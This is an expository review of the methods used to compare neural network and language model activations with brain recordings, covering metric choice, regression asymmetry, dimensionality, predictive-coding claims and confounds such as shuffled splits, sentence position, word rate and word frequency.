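A high brain score is fairly direct evidence that the model's activations contain information linearly related to the recorded brain response, at least for stimuli like those in the experiment.

People who talk about convergence usually want to conclude more than that a model linearly predicts brain responses. They may mean that the model has the same features as the brain, performs the same computation, or has the same concepts. A model can score high even if any of these claims is false.

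Even the modest conclusion requires a metric that is sensitive to the content of the stimuli. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested three common metrics for this. They used recordings of people reading or listening to ordinary language, and eight models from Pythia, a family of research language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models received either the same text as the people or random tokens of the same length. Random tokens carry no information about the passage on clarinets that a person in the scanner is reading, so a model given them should score much lower.

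Linear predictivity fell sharply when random tokens replaced real text. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, compares patterns of similarity without fitting weights, gave about the same score for both. It even gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. RSA separated real from random text, but less clearly than linear predictivity did.

This is a good reason to distrust CKA scores on these datasets, and it counts in favour of linear predictivity. But the test is easy to pass, because random tokens destroy the topic, grammar and word choice along with the meaning, and a metric that depends on any of these will pass. How much of a real score comes from such simple properties has to be measured.

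### The same features?

Suppose that a voxel responds to whether the thing in a picture is alive, and that its noise has the same variance as this signal. The noise ceiling is then $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. Suppose also that the model has a feature for "moves by itself" but none for "alive", and that the two properties have a correlation of 0.9 in the experimenters' pictures. This would happen, for example, if the pictures showed 100 living and 100 non-living things, and five of the living things did not move by themselves while five of the non-living things did.

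The regression puts a weight on "moves by itself", and its predictions correlate with the voxel at 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64. The normalised score is 0.9, so the model seems to capture nearly everything the voxel does. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't reveal the mistake, because they come from the same collection and the two properties are correlated there too.

The researcher now applies the same regression to a new set of pictures with many plants and robots, in which the correlation between the properties is only 0.1. This set would include 45 living things that stay put and 45 non-living things that move. The raw score drops to 0.07 and the normalised score to 0.1, although the voxel and the model are unchanged.

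But a drop in the score doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Suppose a better model represents both "alive" and "moves by itself". Either feature predicts the voxel well in the original pictures, so a regression with a strong ridge penalty will divide the weight between them almost equally. The normalised score is then 0.98 on the original pictures but only about 0.77 on the plants and robots, although this model represents "alive" perfectly. Researchers can find out whether the feature is missing by refitting the regression on pictures that separate the two properties. The better model would then return almost to the ceiling, while the model that has only "moves by itself" would stay at 0.1.

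Real voxels are harder to interpret because each one probably responds to many properties at once. If "alive" accounted for 1% of a voxel's repeatable variance, a model that lacked it but matched everything else could still reach a normalised score of $\sqrt{0.99}$, or about 0.995. No existing dataset could reliably distinguish that from a perfect score of 1.

### What the regression leaves out

The regression predicts the brain's responses from the model's activations, so it doesn't have to explain the activations themselves. If the model has a feature that the brain lacks, the regression can give it a weight of zero. A model could therefore contain thousands of distinctions that no person has ever drawn and still get the same score, as long as it also contains the few that predict the recordings.

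Irrelevant features lower the score when data are limited, because the regression has to learn near-zero weights for them. Suppose the model in the example has 99 more features unrelated to the voxel. With ordinary least squares and 384 training pictures, the expected raw score falls from 0.64 to roughly 0.52. With 10,000 pictures, it is 0.63. The size of the drop depends on how many irrelevant features there are, not on how much they differ from human concepts. Ninety-nine features that matched human concepts perfectly but were irrelevant to this voxel would lower the score by the same amount.

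A score based on predicting brain activity from a model barely detects concepts that the model has and people don't. For very capable models, this matters more than any other limit on brain scores. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that researchers similarly do not treat a network's superhuman memory, or its ability to learn statistical patterns that people cannot perceive, as evidence that it fails as a model of people.

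Some methods deliberately discard a model's other features. To compare models of different sizes fairly, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 128 units from each model, choosing those that responded more strongly to sentences than to a control condition. They reasoned that large models learn many things unrelated to language, and that using all the activations inflates larger models' scores. This is sensible for studying the language network, but it means the comparison hardly reflects whatever else the model has learned.

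Reversing the regression, so that the brain recordings predict the model's activations, would reveal the extra features but wouldn't solve the original problem. In the example with 99 extra features, the voxel would predict "moves by itself" with a score of 0.64 and the other features with a score of zero. The average over all 100 would be less than 0.01, so the researcher would see that most of the model had no counterpart in the recording. But a correlation is the same in both directions, so "alive" and "moves by itself" would remain just as easy to confuse.

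The reverse regression also has a serious weakness, because a feature may be present in the brain but absent from the scan. If the regression fails to predict a feature, the model may have a non-human concept, or the scanner may have missed a human one. Noise now also affects the predictors, which weakens every prediction. The experiment also has to include stimuli that differ in that feature.

A higher score for predicting a model from brain recordings need not mean the model is more human-like either. Karamolegkou and colleagues describe a study in which Gauthier and Levy predicted sentence representations in the language model BERT from the Pereira recordings. Fine-tuning BERT on various language-understanding tasks made its representations harder to predict. The only training that made them easier to predict used scrambled sentences. One possible reason is that a model trained on scrambled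 text keeps less information about word order, so there is less to predict. This reverse regression can give a model a higher score for encoding less information, while the usual regression, which predicts the brain from the model, penalizes extra information only slightly.

### Strong and weak dimensions

A model with more varied activations gives the regression more material to work with. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, asked how much of a vision model's score comes from this variety. They measured it with effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary substantially. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th direction (the $i$-th principal component), then

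$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three units that vary equally and independently have an effective dimensionality of 3. If they always rise and fall together, it is 1, because you can predict the other two from any one of them.

Elmoznino and Bonner used 568 layers from image networks, mostly with one standard architecture, to predict the responses of macaque IT cortex to 3,200 images of objects. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the responses clearly better. This held among untrained networks as well as trained ones, and among layers at the same depth with the same number of units. They found a similar relationship in human fMRI data and when they used RSA, but not in macaque V1.

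Their explanation is partly about probability. A model with a single dimension can predict a brain response only if that dimension is the right one. A model with very many dimensions is likely to include some that overlap with the brain's, even if nothing in its training favoured them. Their theory therefore implies that models with more dimensions should usually predict brain activity better, even when the brain's representation has few. The same asymmetry raises scores here, because a model can gain by representing more things, whether or not the brain represents most of them.

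Higher dimensionality has benefits beyond linear prediction, however. Elmoznino and Bonner also tested how well the networks could learn 50 new object categories from 50 images each, and those with higher dimensionality did much better. High-dimensional representations may therefore be useful for vision in both brains and networks. They note that their method can't measure how many dimensions the visual cortex itself uses.

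Conwell and colleagues, however, found no correlation between effective dimensionality and brain scores when they compared a more varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner replied that architecture affects effective dimensionality in ways unrelated to learning, so the same value means different things in a convolutional network and a transformer. They also noted that Conwell and colleagues had mixed variation between kinds of feature with variation across positions in the image.

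Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, likewise found that effective dimensionality was a poor guide to prediction error, across 32 vision networks. (These also had mixed architectures, so the same reply may apply.) They had a theoretical reason to expect this. The number and strength of a model's dimensions matter, but so does whether the brain's responses lie along the strong ones. Their formula for the error of a ridge regression trained on $p$ stimuli separates the two:

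$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) = \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the share of the brain response that lies along the model's $i$-th direction, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that direction. $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ depend on the penalty, all the strengths and the amount of data, but are the same for every direction. The larger $\lambda_i$ is, the fewer training stimuli it takes to shrink the error along that direction. A model therefore scores well on a small dataset if most of the brain response lies along its strong directions.

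The formula very closely matched the errors that Canatar and colleagues measured for V4 and IT ($R^2$ = 0.97), and matched those for V1 and V2 a little less closely. They also used it to examine why training improves the prediction of IT. They combined the direction strengths of an untrained network with the $W_i$ values of a trained one, and vice versa, and found that the benefit came mainly from the $W_i$ values. This means that training improved the score mainly by bringing the network's directions into line with the brain responses, rather than just by adding more directions.

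This is probably the best reason to resist the view that high scores reflect only a large supply of features. But Canatar and colleagues also found that networks with similar errors could reach them in different ways. Some had large errors along a few directions and others small errors along many. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as ordinary networks but with a different pattern of errors. Equal scores therefore don't imply equal representations. (The differences were smaller than the team had expected, and their theory ignores noise in the neural responses.)

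The formula implies that model rankings may depend on the size of the training set, as Canatar and colleagues warn. Suppose one model carries the relevant information in directions along which its activations vary a lot, while another carries it in directions with little variation because most of its variation concerns something else. The first will do better with a few hundred stimuli, but the second may catch up or overtake it with many thousands. This also qualifies the asymmetry argument, because non-human features that dominate a model's activations could lower its score on a small benchmark, but the effect should fade with enough data.

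### The same computation?

Many researchers have taken the high brain scores of models trained to predict the next word as evidence for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) suggest that the scores may instead be high because these models learn features that help with many tasks, including predicting brain responses. To predict words, a model must learn about grammar, topics and what pronouns refer to, among other things.

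"Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?" compared 97 representations taken from language models, translation systems, word embeddings and simpler tools such as part-of-speech taggers. It measured how well each one predicted fMRI responses in five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. This brain score correlated at 0.847 with how well the representation predicted the next word, similar to earlier findings. It correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.864, with how well the representation could be converted into the other 96, a measure of the representation's general usefulness.

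They then made a deliberately absurd comparison, measuring how well each representation predicted the internal features of a system for translating English into German. This correlated with the brain score at 0.780. A plausible explanation is that good representations of English are useful for many purposes, including translation and brain prediction. The usual reasoning would instead imply that the English-speaking participants' brains were translating the English stories into German, which is less plausible because none of them spoke fluent German.

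The correlations of 0.847 and 0.864 are not significantly different, so they don't show that general usefulness is the right explanation, and Antonello and Huth don't claim that they do. Comparing layers gives somewhat better evidence for it. The ninth layer of GPT-2 Small predicts brain activity best, although the twelfth and last layer is best at predicting the next word. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no significant additional variance anywhere in the cortex. If some part of the brain represented predictions of the next word as GPT-2 does, one might expect the last layer to help there.

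A defender of predictive coding can answer that the brain predicts ideas rather than particular words, or that fMRI is too coarse to detect its predictions. Antonello and Huth accept that both are possible, and they don't consider their results evidence against predictive coding. If the brain has a feature, then a model with that feature should predict brain activity better, other things being equal. They object to the reverse inference, that the brain has whatever features the best models have.

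Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, make a similar point about Goldstein and colleagues' finding that a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins. They reproduced the effect in MEG recordings of people listening to stories. They then repeated the analysis, replacing the recordings first with fixed word embeddings and then with the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict upcoming words.

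The supposed signs of prediction appeared anyway. An upcoming word's embedding "predicted" the sounds that came before it, and in most of the data it did so better for words that were easier to guess. Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out the relation between neighbouring words as an explanation, but that relation is enough to let a regression work backwards from the later word to the earlier one. One of their controls, removing repeated word pairs, didn't eliminate the effect in the speech sounds. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the study, Antonello (2026) concludes that encoding methods are correlational and can't establish causal claims on their own.

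These studies weaken the claim that brains and language models do the same thing, but they still allow a weaker kind of convergence. If the same features are useful for many tasks, brains and models could both acquire them for different reasons. Antonello and Huth's explanation makes this fairly likely for broad properties of language. It gives much less reason to expect brains and models to agree on a concept's exact boundaries, because two slightly different boundaries can be almost equally useful on ordinary text.

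### The same concepts?

A regression from a model's activations to a voxel's response doesn't test whether the model separates living from non-living things in the same place people do, because the voxel's response isn't a human judgement. In the control experiment by Yamins and colleagues, even perfect category labels predicted neural responses less well than a neural network did.

A good linear prediction also doesn't show that the model uses the information its activations contain. Suppose that whether something is alive can be read linearly from a middle layer, but the later layers discard this information and the model's answers never depend on it. The regression would give the same score as if the model relied on the distinction constantly. Brain data can't tell these cases apart, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

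### How strong is the inference?

Guest and Martin set out the reasoning behind many claims about brains and networks as a formal argument: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do; this model correlates with the data; therefore, it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but they doubt that anyone really believes the first premise. Very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

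The premise is that a model that correlates with human data does what humans do. If that were true, a model that does not do what humans do could not correlate with the data. Adversarial images can make a network classify an obvious panda as a gibbon, which people don't do. Yet researchers do not conclude that the network must fail to correlate with human data. They say that it needs different training or some extra mechanism. Researchers thus rely on the premise only when a model succeeds.

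A more believable premise is the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with the data. But then a correlation doesn't prove that the model does what humans do, because other kinds of model may correlate too. Inferring that it does would be affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin consider a good fit necessary but not sufficient.

Most scientists would answer that they are weighing evidence rather than writing proofs, and Guest and Martin themselves say they don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. How strongly a high score supports the conclusion that a model has human concepts depends on how often models without them also score high. Suppose a model with human concepts has a 95% chance of a high score, and we start out thinking a given model is equally likely to have them or not. If models without human concepts score high only 5% of the time, a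 high score should raise our confidence that the model has them to 95%. If they score high 80% of the time, our confidence should rise only to 54%.

Nobody knows exactly how common high scores are, but they are not rare. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures and found that all of them did well after training and fitting. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, scored 47 vision models on recordings of people watching short videos. For most brain regions, several quite different models were effectively tied with the best one. These results could mean that the models have converged on the same representation, as the convergence hypothesis predicts, or that the scores are insensitive to differences between models. A series of studies cited by Canatar and colleagues makes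 the second explanation more likely, because models with similar scores differed clearly in other ways, including how they responded to distorted images and how well they matched human judgements of similarity. Höfling and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts brain activity can be a good tool for neuroscience without being a good account of what the brain computes.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reject the common claim that neural networks are the best models of how people recognise objects. Because of problems like these, they argue that researchers should stop competing to make the best predictions and try to explain the results of experiments that vary one property at a time to test a hypothesis. In the "alive" example, such an experiment would show people and models pictures of plants and robots.

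A blog post about Bowers and colleagues' argument, Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), gives an example from vision. A network classifies objects made of several parts as well as people do. But when the experimenter swaps the vertical positions of the parts, people change their classification and the network does not. The network seems to have learned which parts were present, which was enough for the training images, while people had also noticed how the parts were arranged. Bowers and colleagues partly blame peer review for the shortage of such tests, because they think it rewards studies that emphasise similarities between networks and people.

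*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues together with replies. Schrimpf and other builders of Brain-Score objected that Bowers and colleagues attacked the leading models of vision without producing alternatives, and that they avoided the public platforms on which researchers can compare models. Bowers and colleagues answered that they had never proposed abandoning neural networks as a way to test hypotheses about vision. They complained that researchers emphasised success on observational benchmarks and played down failures. They also disputed the assumption that a serious model of vision must be able to process actual images.

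Schrimpf and colleagues have a fair point if the goal is to find the best available model of vision. A flawed model that makes predictions for any image may be more useful than a list of its flaws, and public benchmarks make it harder for researchers to choose only flattering comparisons. But their objection matters little to whether models share human concepts. A network can be the best existing model of the visual cortex and still draw the boundary of "alive" in the wrong place, and the lack of a rival model doesn't correct that error. The two sides' methods are also easier to combine than they appear in the exchange, because a public benchmark could include stimuli chosen to separate properties that usually occur together.

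## How much of a language model's score comes from timing, word frequency and context length?

Many simple properties of the text that people read or hear during a brain recording vary with its meaning. The fourth sentence of a passage, for example, differs from the first in what it says, but it also has more text before it, and the reader has been at the task for longer. Such a property is a confound if it affects both the brain recording and the model's activations. The regression can then use its effect on the activations to predict its effect on the recording, even if neither effect has much to do with what the text means.

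### Closeness in time

Brain recordings drift over time because people get bored, their heads settle into the cushion and the scanner warms up. Two measurements a few seconds apart are therefore usually more alike than two taken ten minutes apart, whatever the person is reading. Preprocessing removes only the slowest part of this drift. The filter used on the Pereira2018 recordings removes fluctuations with periods longer than about 200 seconds, but a four-sentence passage lasts little more than half a minute, so a good deal of drift can remain between one passage and the next.

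A language model's activations also change slowly. GPT2-XL reads each sentence together with the earlier ones in its passage, so its activations for four sentences about the clarinet are more similar to one another than to its activations for a sentence about a hurricane.

How much timing inflates a language model's score depends on how the researcher picks the test sentences. In a shuffled split, sentences are assigned to the training or test set at random, so the regression may train on the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage about the clarinet and then be tested on the second. If a voxel's response happened to be high throughout that half minute, the regression learns to associate clarinet-like activations with a high response and correctly predicts the response to the second sentence, even if the high response had nothing to do with the text. A contiguous split prevents this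 by holding out the whole passage.

Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline, the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM), to measure how well a model can score using only closeness in time. It represents each sentence as a list of numbers, with one slot for every sentence in the dataset. The largest number is in the sentence's own slot, its neighbours in the same passage have smaller numbers, and every other slot has a zero. For example, the second sentence of the four-sentence clarinet passage might have 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in that passage's slots and zeros in the hundreds of others. The lists contain no information about words, grammar or topic, except where one passage ends and another begins.

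Under shuffled splits, OASM predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets from the 2021 language study. GPT2-XL was never significantly ahead, however the researchers pooled its activations and with or without a ridge penalty. Under contiguous splits, OASM scores zero by design, because the slots for a held-out passage contain only zeros during training, so the regression can't learn anything about them. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above zero.

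### Dividing up the explained variance

Two models with equal scores might predict different parts of the signal. Variance partitioning checks for this by fitting three regressions, one with the language model's activations, one with the confound and one with both. Suppose that the language model explains 0.10 of the variance in held-out recordings (its $R^2$), the confound explains 0.09, and the two together explain 0.11. Adding the language model to the confound gains only 0.02. The confound could have explained the other 0.08 of the language model's 0.10, so 80% of what the language model explains is shared:

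$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{confound}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}} = 1 - \frac{0.11 - 0.09}{0.10} = 0.80$$

The language model and the confound share 0.08 of their scores, and the arithmetic doesn't show which of them should get the credit. The shared part is 80% of the language model's score, but that doesn't make it spurious. It is also 89% of the confound's 0.09, since adding the confound to the language model gains only 0.01. The voxel may follow the passage of time, in which case the language model benefits because its activations also change slowly. Or it may respond to the topic, in which case OASM benefits because the topic changes whenever the passage does. For this reason, Hadidi and colleagues accept that some of what OASM predicts is probably linguistic. The remaining 20% of the language model's score could also be spurious, since it may come from another confound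 that nobody included.

Under shuffled splits, OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014. Adding GPT2-XL to OASM significantly improved the prediction in about 20% of Pereira2018's voxels, 30% of Fedorenko2016's electrodes and none of Blank2014's 60 brain regions. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint from the same group, reports 81.5% for the larger Pereira2018 experiment and 62.7% for the smaller one.

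The Blank2014 figure is the least reliable because GPT2-XL explains almost no variance in that dataset, and the formula divides by that variance, $R^2_{\text{model}}$. If $R^2_{\text{model}}$ is 0.002, an error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the share by 50 percentage points.

### Layers and rankings

Shuffled splits don't raise every score by the same amount, so they can distort comparisons between models. On Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest under shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest under contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on the pooling method. Blank2014 also showed a reversal with two of the three pooling methods. On Fedorenko2016, which uses much faster electrical recordings, the two patterns broadly agreed. A researcher who used the shuffled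 fMRI scores to find the most brain-like part of GPT2-XL would therefore have chosen the wrong layers.

Hadidi and colleagues repeated the main comparisons of the 2021 study with contiguous splits and about 45 models, including 36 from the original list. The 2021 study had found that models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, scored higher than models that read in both directions. This advantage disappeared when each model used its best pooling method. Much of the advantage had come from last-token pooling. Even with contiguous splits, the left-to-right model scored significantly higher in 51% of pairwise comparisons on Pereira2018 when this method was used, compared with fewer than 10% for either of the other methods.

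The 2021 study also reported that models that did well on one dataset did well on the others, and that models better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores. With contiguous splits, both relations appeared only when the comparison included two static word-embedding models. These two predict words poorly and have low brain scores, so they can produce a correlation almost by themselves. Among the remaining models, scores on different datasets were significantly correlated in only one of nine tests that used a single pooling method throughout, and next-word prediction was not reliably related to brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues limit this conclusion to the three datasets, because studies with longer stories and more data have often found a positive relation.

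They found eight studies that used shuffled splits, and only one, by Kauf and colleagues, clearly said so. Among 28 language studies of other brain recordings, only one used shuffled splits. The error therefore affects a small but influential part of the literature.

Kauf and colleagues pointed out one advantage of shuffled splits, which is that the training set covers more of the meanings in the test set. Hadidi and colleagues kept most of this benefit by holding out at most one passage per topic at a time. When the clarinet passage was in the test set, the accordion, piano and violin passages could stay in training. AlKhamissi and colleagues were stricter and held out whole topics, which halved the raw score of trained models on Pereira2018. Some of that drop comes from removing the unfair help. But a regression trained without any passages about musical instruments may also give poor weights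 to features that matter only for instruments, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits don't control for properties that recur in every passage, such as sentence position. A regression can learn from the training passages how a voxel responds to first sentences, then use that to predict its response to the first sentence of a new passage on any subject.

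Position affects the recordings differently in each dataset. In Fedorenko2016, neural activity rises from the first word of a sentence to the eighth, the original experiment's main finding. In Blank2014, the signal changes over the start of each story. Antonello and colleagues had seen a similar effect in the first 100 seconds of other story recordings and dropped that part from their test data. In Pereira2018, many passages share a structure, so a sentence's position is related to the kind of information it contains. GPT2-XL's activations also contain information about position, because the model adds a different list of numbers to its input at each place in the text.

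Word rate is the number of words a person reads or hears during each brain measurement. Every sentence in Pereira2018 stayed on the screen for four seconds, so a longer sentence gave the reader more to do in the same time. In Blank2014, a two-second scan covers more words when the speaker talks fast. If researchers add up the model's activations for all the tokens in a sentence or scan, the total also grows with the number of words.

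Hadidi and colleagues combined position and word rate in a second baseline. For Pereira2018, it has five numbers per sentence, four for position and one for length, while a layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600. Under contiguous splits, the baseline did about as well as static word embeddings on Pereira2018, rivalled the language models on Fedorenko2016 and beat every language model they tried on Blank2014. For Blank2014, it used only the time since the story began and the number of words in the current scan to predict activity in a listener's language network.

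The comparison is slightly unfair to language models, as Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge. With a few hundred noisy measurements, a regression on 1,600 features overfits more than a regression on five. They gave the small and large feature sets separate ridge penalties, which reduces the overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. They also looked only at the language network, where position and word rate may matter more than elsewhere in the brain.

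It is also unclear whether word position is a nuisance variable. Fedorenko et al. (2016) interpreted the rising activity as the brain building up the meaning of the sentence. If that is right, a baseline that counts words from one to eight does well because meaning accumulates at about that rate, and the shared variance includes part of the process that researchers hope to find. But because the sentences all have eight words and similar grammar, the data can't distinguish the accumulation of meaning from counting.

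### Word frequency and word meaning

Common words tend to be shorter, easier to predict and quicker to read than rare ones, and any of these differences can affect the brain's response. If a model gives each word its own numbers, as the random table that Pasquiou and colleagues tested did, the regression can learn the average response to a word such as "the". A model's score can therefore benefit from these differences even if the model doesn't represent frequency itself. Schönmann and colleagues also found that an arbitrary list of 300 numbers for each word predicted MEG recordings remarkably well, though less well than learned embeddings.

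Hadidi and colleagues represented individual words with GloVe, a set of static embeddings learned from which words tend to occur near each other. GloVe places "clarinet" near "violin" and also reflects how common a word is. On Pereira2018, position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. On the other two datasets, GloVe added nothing, and position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% of that variance in Fedorenko2016 and nearly all of it in Blank2014. Adding GPT2-XL to these baselines significantly improved the prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels in Pereira2018, 4.7% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the regions in Blank2014. Results were similar for three other language models, including a Llama model with three billion parameters.

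These figures do not isolate word frequency, because GloVe mixes it with meaning. Whether GloVe should count as a confound depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether GPT2-XL combines words in context as the brain does should subtract GloVe, which ignores context. But for the claim that models share human concepts, subtracting GloVe removes part of the evidence, because GloVe places "clarinet" near "violin", as a shared concept of a musical instrument would.

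A better test for concepts is whether GloVe predicts anything beyond position and word rate. On Pereira2018, adding GloVe to them significantly improved the prediction in only 7.6% of voxels. Position and word rate accounted for around 55% of the variance that GloVe explained, and the rest of that variance may reflect word meaning, frequency or both.

Kauf and colleagues had used the same dataset, Pereira2018, to test whether word meaning or sentence structure contributes more to brain scores. They altered the sentences given to the model, for instance by changing the word order, and concluded that word meaning contributes more. Hadidi and colleagues tested sentence structure on its own. For each sentence, they generated 100 others with the same grammar but different content words, then averaged GPT2-XL's activations over them so that the meanings cancelled out. Position and word rate accounted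 for over 80% of what this measure of structure explained, and it improved on them in almost no voxels. Word meaning kept more of its predictive power than structure did, which fits Kauf and colleagues' ranking. But simple properties account for so much of both that Hadidi and colleagues think Pereira2018 is unsuitable for settling the question.

Language models still beat static embeddings on all three datasets under contiguous splits. On Pereira2018, with two of the three pooling methods, GPT2-XL was also significantly better than position, word rate and GloVe combined. So context probably adds something, although it accounts for a small part of the score on these recordings.

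### Why untrained models predict anything

An untrained language model has learned nothing about English, so its scores are useful for finding confounds. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how the activations of an untrained GPT2-XL come to encode sentence length and position.

The activations encode sentence length because of GELU, a function the network applies inside each layer. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, so random inputs that average zero produce outputs that average more than zero (about 0.28 for inputs from a standard normal distribution). This gives every token's activations a small constant component. Summing the activations across a sentence also sums this constant, so a sentence of 20 tokens has twice as much of it as a sentence of 10, and a linear regression can recover the sentence's length. The activations also encode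 position, because an untrained GPT2-XL still adds a list of numbers for each place in the text. These numbers are random but the same for every passage, so the activations for the third sentence of one passage resemble those for the third sentence of another.

Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position together predicted the Pereira2018 recordings better than any combination that included the untrained network. Hadidi and colleagues extended this to all three datasets and found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained. Adding the network did not significantly improve the prediction in any voxel, electrode or region. The ambiguity of shared variance matters less here, because an untrained network has no knowledge of meaning that could be wrongly attributed to the baseline.

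AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret untrained scores more favourably. When whole topics were held out, untrained models lost more than trained ones but still scored about half as high. To find out why, the team compared several untrained architectures on five datasets. Architectures that combine information from successive words did better than those that process only the last word, and even a plain average over the words helped. Within a single transformer block, the best combination was positional encoding and attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. They conclude that untrained models align with the brain because they integrate context.

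These findings are more compatible than the two interpretations suggest. Holding out whole topics doesn't control for position, because every topic has a first and a fourth sentence. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the type of positional encoding made a notable difference. They suggest that adding fixed position signals to the input may help a model track where it is in a sentence, which is close to Hadidi and colleagues' explanation. Separating context integration from position requires putting position and word rate into the regression first, then checking whether the untrained model adds anything. Untrained GPT2-XL added nothing on the three datasets from the 2021 study.

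Models trained on protein sequences may not contradict this, even though they have much the same architecture as language models and scored almost nothing in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*. A protein model's vocabulary consists mostly of single letters that stand for amino acids, so it receives English words as fragments or unknown symbols. Its low score may partly reflect this inability to process the sentences.

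The same study switched off the positional encodings in trained language models, which lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, compared with the best model's score of 0.65. It interprets this as evidence that word order and grammar matter to the score. The drop could also mean that the score had depended on position itself, or that the models broke down because they had learned to process text with those encodings. The test used five 80/20 splits of the 243 sentences from the smaller Pereira2018 experiment, but the study doesn't specify whether sentences from the same passage were in both the training and test sets.

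### How much earlier text the model receives

A language model processes the same word differently after 600 words of text than after 20. A listener's brain is also in a different state ten minutes into a story than at the start. In Pereira2018, the amount of context can't be separated from position, because the first sentence of a passage has no text before it and the fourth always follows three sentences.

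According to Hadidi and colleagues, the 2021 study mistakenly gave models context for each sentence from the same topic category as well as from the sentence's own passage. This would tend to make a model's activations more similar within a topic, which raises its score under a shuffled split.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) examined which earlier words a brain prediction depends on. They used the *Harry Potter* recordings, in which word rate cannot vary because every scan covers four words. They gave five models with one to two billion parameters a context of 640 words and fitted the usual regression. They worked backwards through the regression and the model to calculate how strongly each earlier word influenced the error in the predicted brain response. They did the same for the model's prediction of the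 next word and compared the results.

Next-word prediction and brain prediction depended on largely different words. For each one, the researchers took the smallest set of words that carried 10% of the total influence. The overlap between the two sets was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 means no words in common and 1 means identical sets. Chance would give almost zero, so the sets are loosely related. Next-word prediction relied heavily on the most recent words and, to a lesser extent, on the very beginning of the context. Brain prediction relied less on the beginning, and in four of the five models its reliance on recent words was stronger but spread over a wider stretch.

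The most influential words for brain prediction also included more words that annotators had marked for meaning or for their role in the story than those for next-word prediction did. At a threshold of 60% of the total influence, brain prediction drew on about 33% of the semantic features in the text, compared with about 20% for next-word prediction. This is some evidence that brain scores reflect meaning. The beginning of the context also mattered less to brain prediction, which gives some reason to doubt that the scores depend mainly on how models treat the edges of their context.

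But some of the pattern may come from how the regression works. It uses activations from four scans, which cover 16 words, to allow for the slow blood response, whereas next-word prediction only has to produce the word that follows the last one. We would therefore expect a wider peak over recent words even if the brain did nothing special with them. The method also shows which words the fitted prediction uses, but not which of their properties. "Wand" may matter because of its meaning, or because it is rarer than "the". Proietti and colleagues found similar patterns of overlap and spread in a second set of recordings, of people listening to stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*, but they compared word types only in the *Harry Potter* data.

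### Words the listener has not heard yet

Neighbouring words are a confound too, and are hard to remove. Goldstein and colleagues reported that a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins, but Schönmann and colleagues found that it also predicts the speech sounds that came before the word.

One possible remedy is to subtract from each word's embedding whatever the previous word's embedding can predict. Schönmann and colleagues tried this with recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. A word's adjusted embedding no longer predicted the embeddings before it, but it still predicted the earlier speech sounds, and did so better for words that were easier to guess.

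Subtracting the predictable part of a word's embedding can leave the confound in place, because the adjusted embedding still identifies the word. If researchers remove everything from the embedding of "Holmes" that is predictable from "Sherlock", the result is still a distinctive list of numbers, and the regression can learn again that this list tends to follow the sound of "Sherlock". Changing the embeddings doesn't change the speech or the brain's response to it, so both still contain the link between the two words. The same problem arises with any confound that researchers subtract from a model's activations but leave in the recordings.

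A second dataset, in which 27 people listened to computer-generated speech, supports this explanation. Here the speech sounds before easily guessed words were no easier to predict than those before other words, and the brain recordings didn't show the advantage either. In both datasets, the brain recordings showed the same pattern as the speech sounds.

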